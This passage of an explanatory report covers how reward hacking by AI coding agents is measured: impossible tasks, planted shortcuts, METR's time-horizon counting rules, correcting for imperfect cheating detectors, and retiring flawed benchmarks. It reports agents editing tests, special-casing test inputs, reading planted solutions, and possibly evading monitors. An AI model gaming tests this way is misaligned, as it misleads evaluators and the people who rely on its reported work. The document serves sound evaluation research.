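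3. Check that the original correct solution and an empty one both fail the new tests, and discard the task if either passes.
4. Tell the agent to follow the description, and to stop and report any test that conflicts with it.
5. Count the passes. The pass rate is the cheating rate.

The check in step 3 removed up to 8.8 percent of the altered SWE-bench Verified tasks, leaving 349. A second set has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles with no standard solutions to check against.

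GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test result had been altered, and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered result. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it.

The cheating rate also depended on the agent's instructions and permissions. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent, but o3's was still 33 percent. Letting agents stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the original benchmark. When the tests were read-only, honest performance recovered and agents could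 no longer edit the tests, but they could still write code to suit them. Reports of a cheating rate should therefore include the prompt and permissions used.

An agent facing an impossible task can only cheat, fail or stop, so its cheating rate doesn't measure how many of its passes on ordinary tasks are exploits. The benchmark has also become less useful for comparing models. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four newer models on samples of 100 tasks, and each cheated on 78 to 100 percent of them.

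### Planted shortcuts

A *hack-verifiable environment* contains a shortcut that the designer planted and a program that records when an agent uses it. Unlike an impossible task, it can be completed without cheating.

The first version used 21 text games. Depending on the game, an agent could open a file with the answer, exploit a bug in the rules, or read or edit its opponent's instructions. Each session lasted three games, and the 12 models' average exploitation rates ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 percent of sessions. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but exploited a bug in 28 percent of the relevant sessions, so a low rate for one shortcut is little evidence of a low rate for the others. The samples were also small. With 25 sessions, a measured rate of 28 percent is consistent with a true rate from about 12 to 49 percent.

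*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each task has an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and a monitor logs any access to these files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed them.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
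|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, but with fewer than 90 runs per condition, the increase could be due to chance. Specific warnings worked much better, but a designer can only warn about shortcuts somebody already knows about. Roth and colleagues therefore consider the general warning the most realistic condition.

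The paper describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor records only the planted shortcuts. But opening a file is not always cheating. A note in the folder explains what the files are for, and the text printed in the paper doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests, and it offered to redo the task without them. A planted answer is also easier to find than most real flaws, so the table shows what agents do when they have an opportunity, not what share of ordinary benchmark scores comes from exploits.

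Tests with planted shortcuts and tests with impossible tasks can rank models differently. Among the four models that took both, GLM-5.2 had the highest reward-hacking rate with planted shortcuts and the lowest on impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another reward-hacking benchmark, none of the four had a rate above 2 percent.

Their results also differ on difficulty. Agents used planted shortcuts more often on harder tasks, whereas in *ImpossibleBench* they cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. This is probably because an agent that can solve a task has less need of a planted shortcut. No agent can honestly pass an impossible task, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating may require understanding the code, which takes longer in a complicated project.

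### One model, three time horizons

Once an evaluator has found exploits, it has to decide how to count them. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. The last column shows the same choice for 100 invented attempts at long tasks, with 30 honest passes, 30 exploits and 40 failures.

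| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Invented pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | 60 of 100 (60%) |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the model does the task as intended. The resulting score reflects both ability and the tendency to cheat, so it can underestimate what the model could do without an exploit. In the invented example, some of the 30 exploits may have been on tasks the model could have solved honestly.

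Discarding the runs where the model cheated would estimate that ability if the cheating were random. But models often cheat more on hard tasks, so the remaining runs are unrepresentative. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

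When cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model satisfies the scorer by any means. In the invented example, this score is an upper limit on honest ability, and the score that counts cheating as failure is a lower limit. If blocking the exploits left the honest passes unchanged, the pass rate would be between 30 and 60 percent.

METR did not call any of its three figures a robust measurement. All three depend on how well METR detected cheating, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. The choice of figure also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

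METR therefore used independent evidence, including other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. An evaluator in this position should publish the number of cheating runs and the results under all three rules, so that readers can choose the rule that fits their question.

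### Correcting for an imperfect detector

All three rules assume that the evaluator knows which runs involved cheating. In practice, a detector misses some exploits and flags some honest work. Its *sensitivity* is the share of exploits it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest passes it flags. If both are known, the evaluator can estimate the true number of exploits:

exploits = (flagged − false-alarm rate × passes) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

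Suppose a system passes 80 of 100 tasks and the detector flags 20 of those passes. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the estimate is

(20 − 0.05 × 80) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 16 / 0.75 ≈ 21

That leaves about 59 honest passes. Removing the flagged runs would have left 60, which is close only because the detector's errors nearly cancel out. It flagged about three honest runs and missed about four exploits.

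False alarms and missed exploits don't cancel out with a weaker detector. *ImpossibleBench* is a convenient way to measure sensitivity, because every pass is known to be a cheat. LLM monitors flagged 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on its LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. With a sensitivity of 42 percent and the same 20 flags, the estimate rises to 43 exploits, leaving 37 honest passes.

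Even if both rates are exactly right, the number of flags varies by chance, so 20 flags among 80 passes is consistent with about 11 to 31 exploits. A sensitivity measured on one kind of exploit also may not hold for another.

People can check the estimate by reading all 20 flagged runs and a random 20 of the other 60. If they confirm 17 of the flagged runs as exploits and find one exploit in the sample, the new estimate is 17 + 3 × 1 = 20, because the sample is a third of the unflagged runs. This method doesn't depend on a sensitivity measured elsewhere, but one exploit in a sample of 20 is weak evidence, so a larger sample would be better.

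The evaluator should repeat the check for each new model. If the number of flags falls, the model may be cheating less or the detector may be missing more of the cheating. METR raises the same concern about future models, which may show fewer signs of bad behaviour because they have learned to avoid detection.

### Repairing, rescoring or withdrawing a metric

A metric can also be worth dropping because it rejects correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and most of the faults its audit found were of this kind. Of the 138 problems its engineers reviewed, 35.5 percent had tests that required code details the description didn't specify, and 18.8 percent had tests for features it didn't mention. For example, one problem came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covered only one of the bugs, but the tests checked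 for all three fixes.

If the roughly 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass and the other 418 were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent. OpenAI put the best score so far at 80.9 percent. The leaked solutions also raised scores, by an amount that depended on what each model had memorized, so no single correction would have made the scores comparable.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to screen out this kind of fault. Three engineers examined each of 1,699 earlier problems, and OpenAI kept 500. After withdrawing its support for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but it retracted that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark later in 2026.

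Most of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro also penalised honest work. Engineers working with OpenAI judged that tests checking too little were the main fault in 9.4 percent of all the tasks, just over a quarter of those they considered broken. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because of the copied solutions, which are the opposite problem.

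San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, argue that the field has lacked guidance on when to retire a benchmark, and they distinguish full from partial retirement. The cases above suggest these criteria:

| What the checks find | Response |
|---|---|
| A flaw that the designers can remove while honest work still passes | Repair the metric and publish a new version |
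| A faulty scorer, with saved outputs that contain everything the corrected one needs | Rescore the old runs |
| A limited number of tasks that nobody can repair | Drop those tasks and recompute every score without them |
| Answers that systems have probably memorised, or errors larger than the differences people want to measure | Withdraw the metric |

The last criterion depends on how people use the score. Suppose that, after allowing for exploits and faulty tests, one system's true pass rate is between 62 and 70 percent and another's is between 65 and 73 percent. The metric can't show which is better, but it can still show that both are far better than a system that scores 20 percent. The metric's owners could stop using it for rankings and keep it as a rough check.

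People should set these limits before seeing which systems a change would help or hurt. They also need to audit a replacement before recommending it. OpenAI now hopes experienced software developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, because descriptions and tests taken from old projects were never meant to form self-contained tasks.
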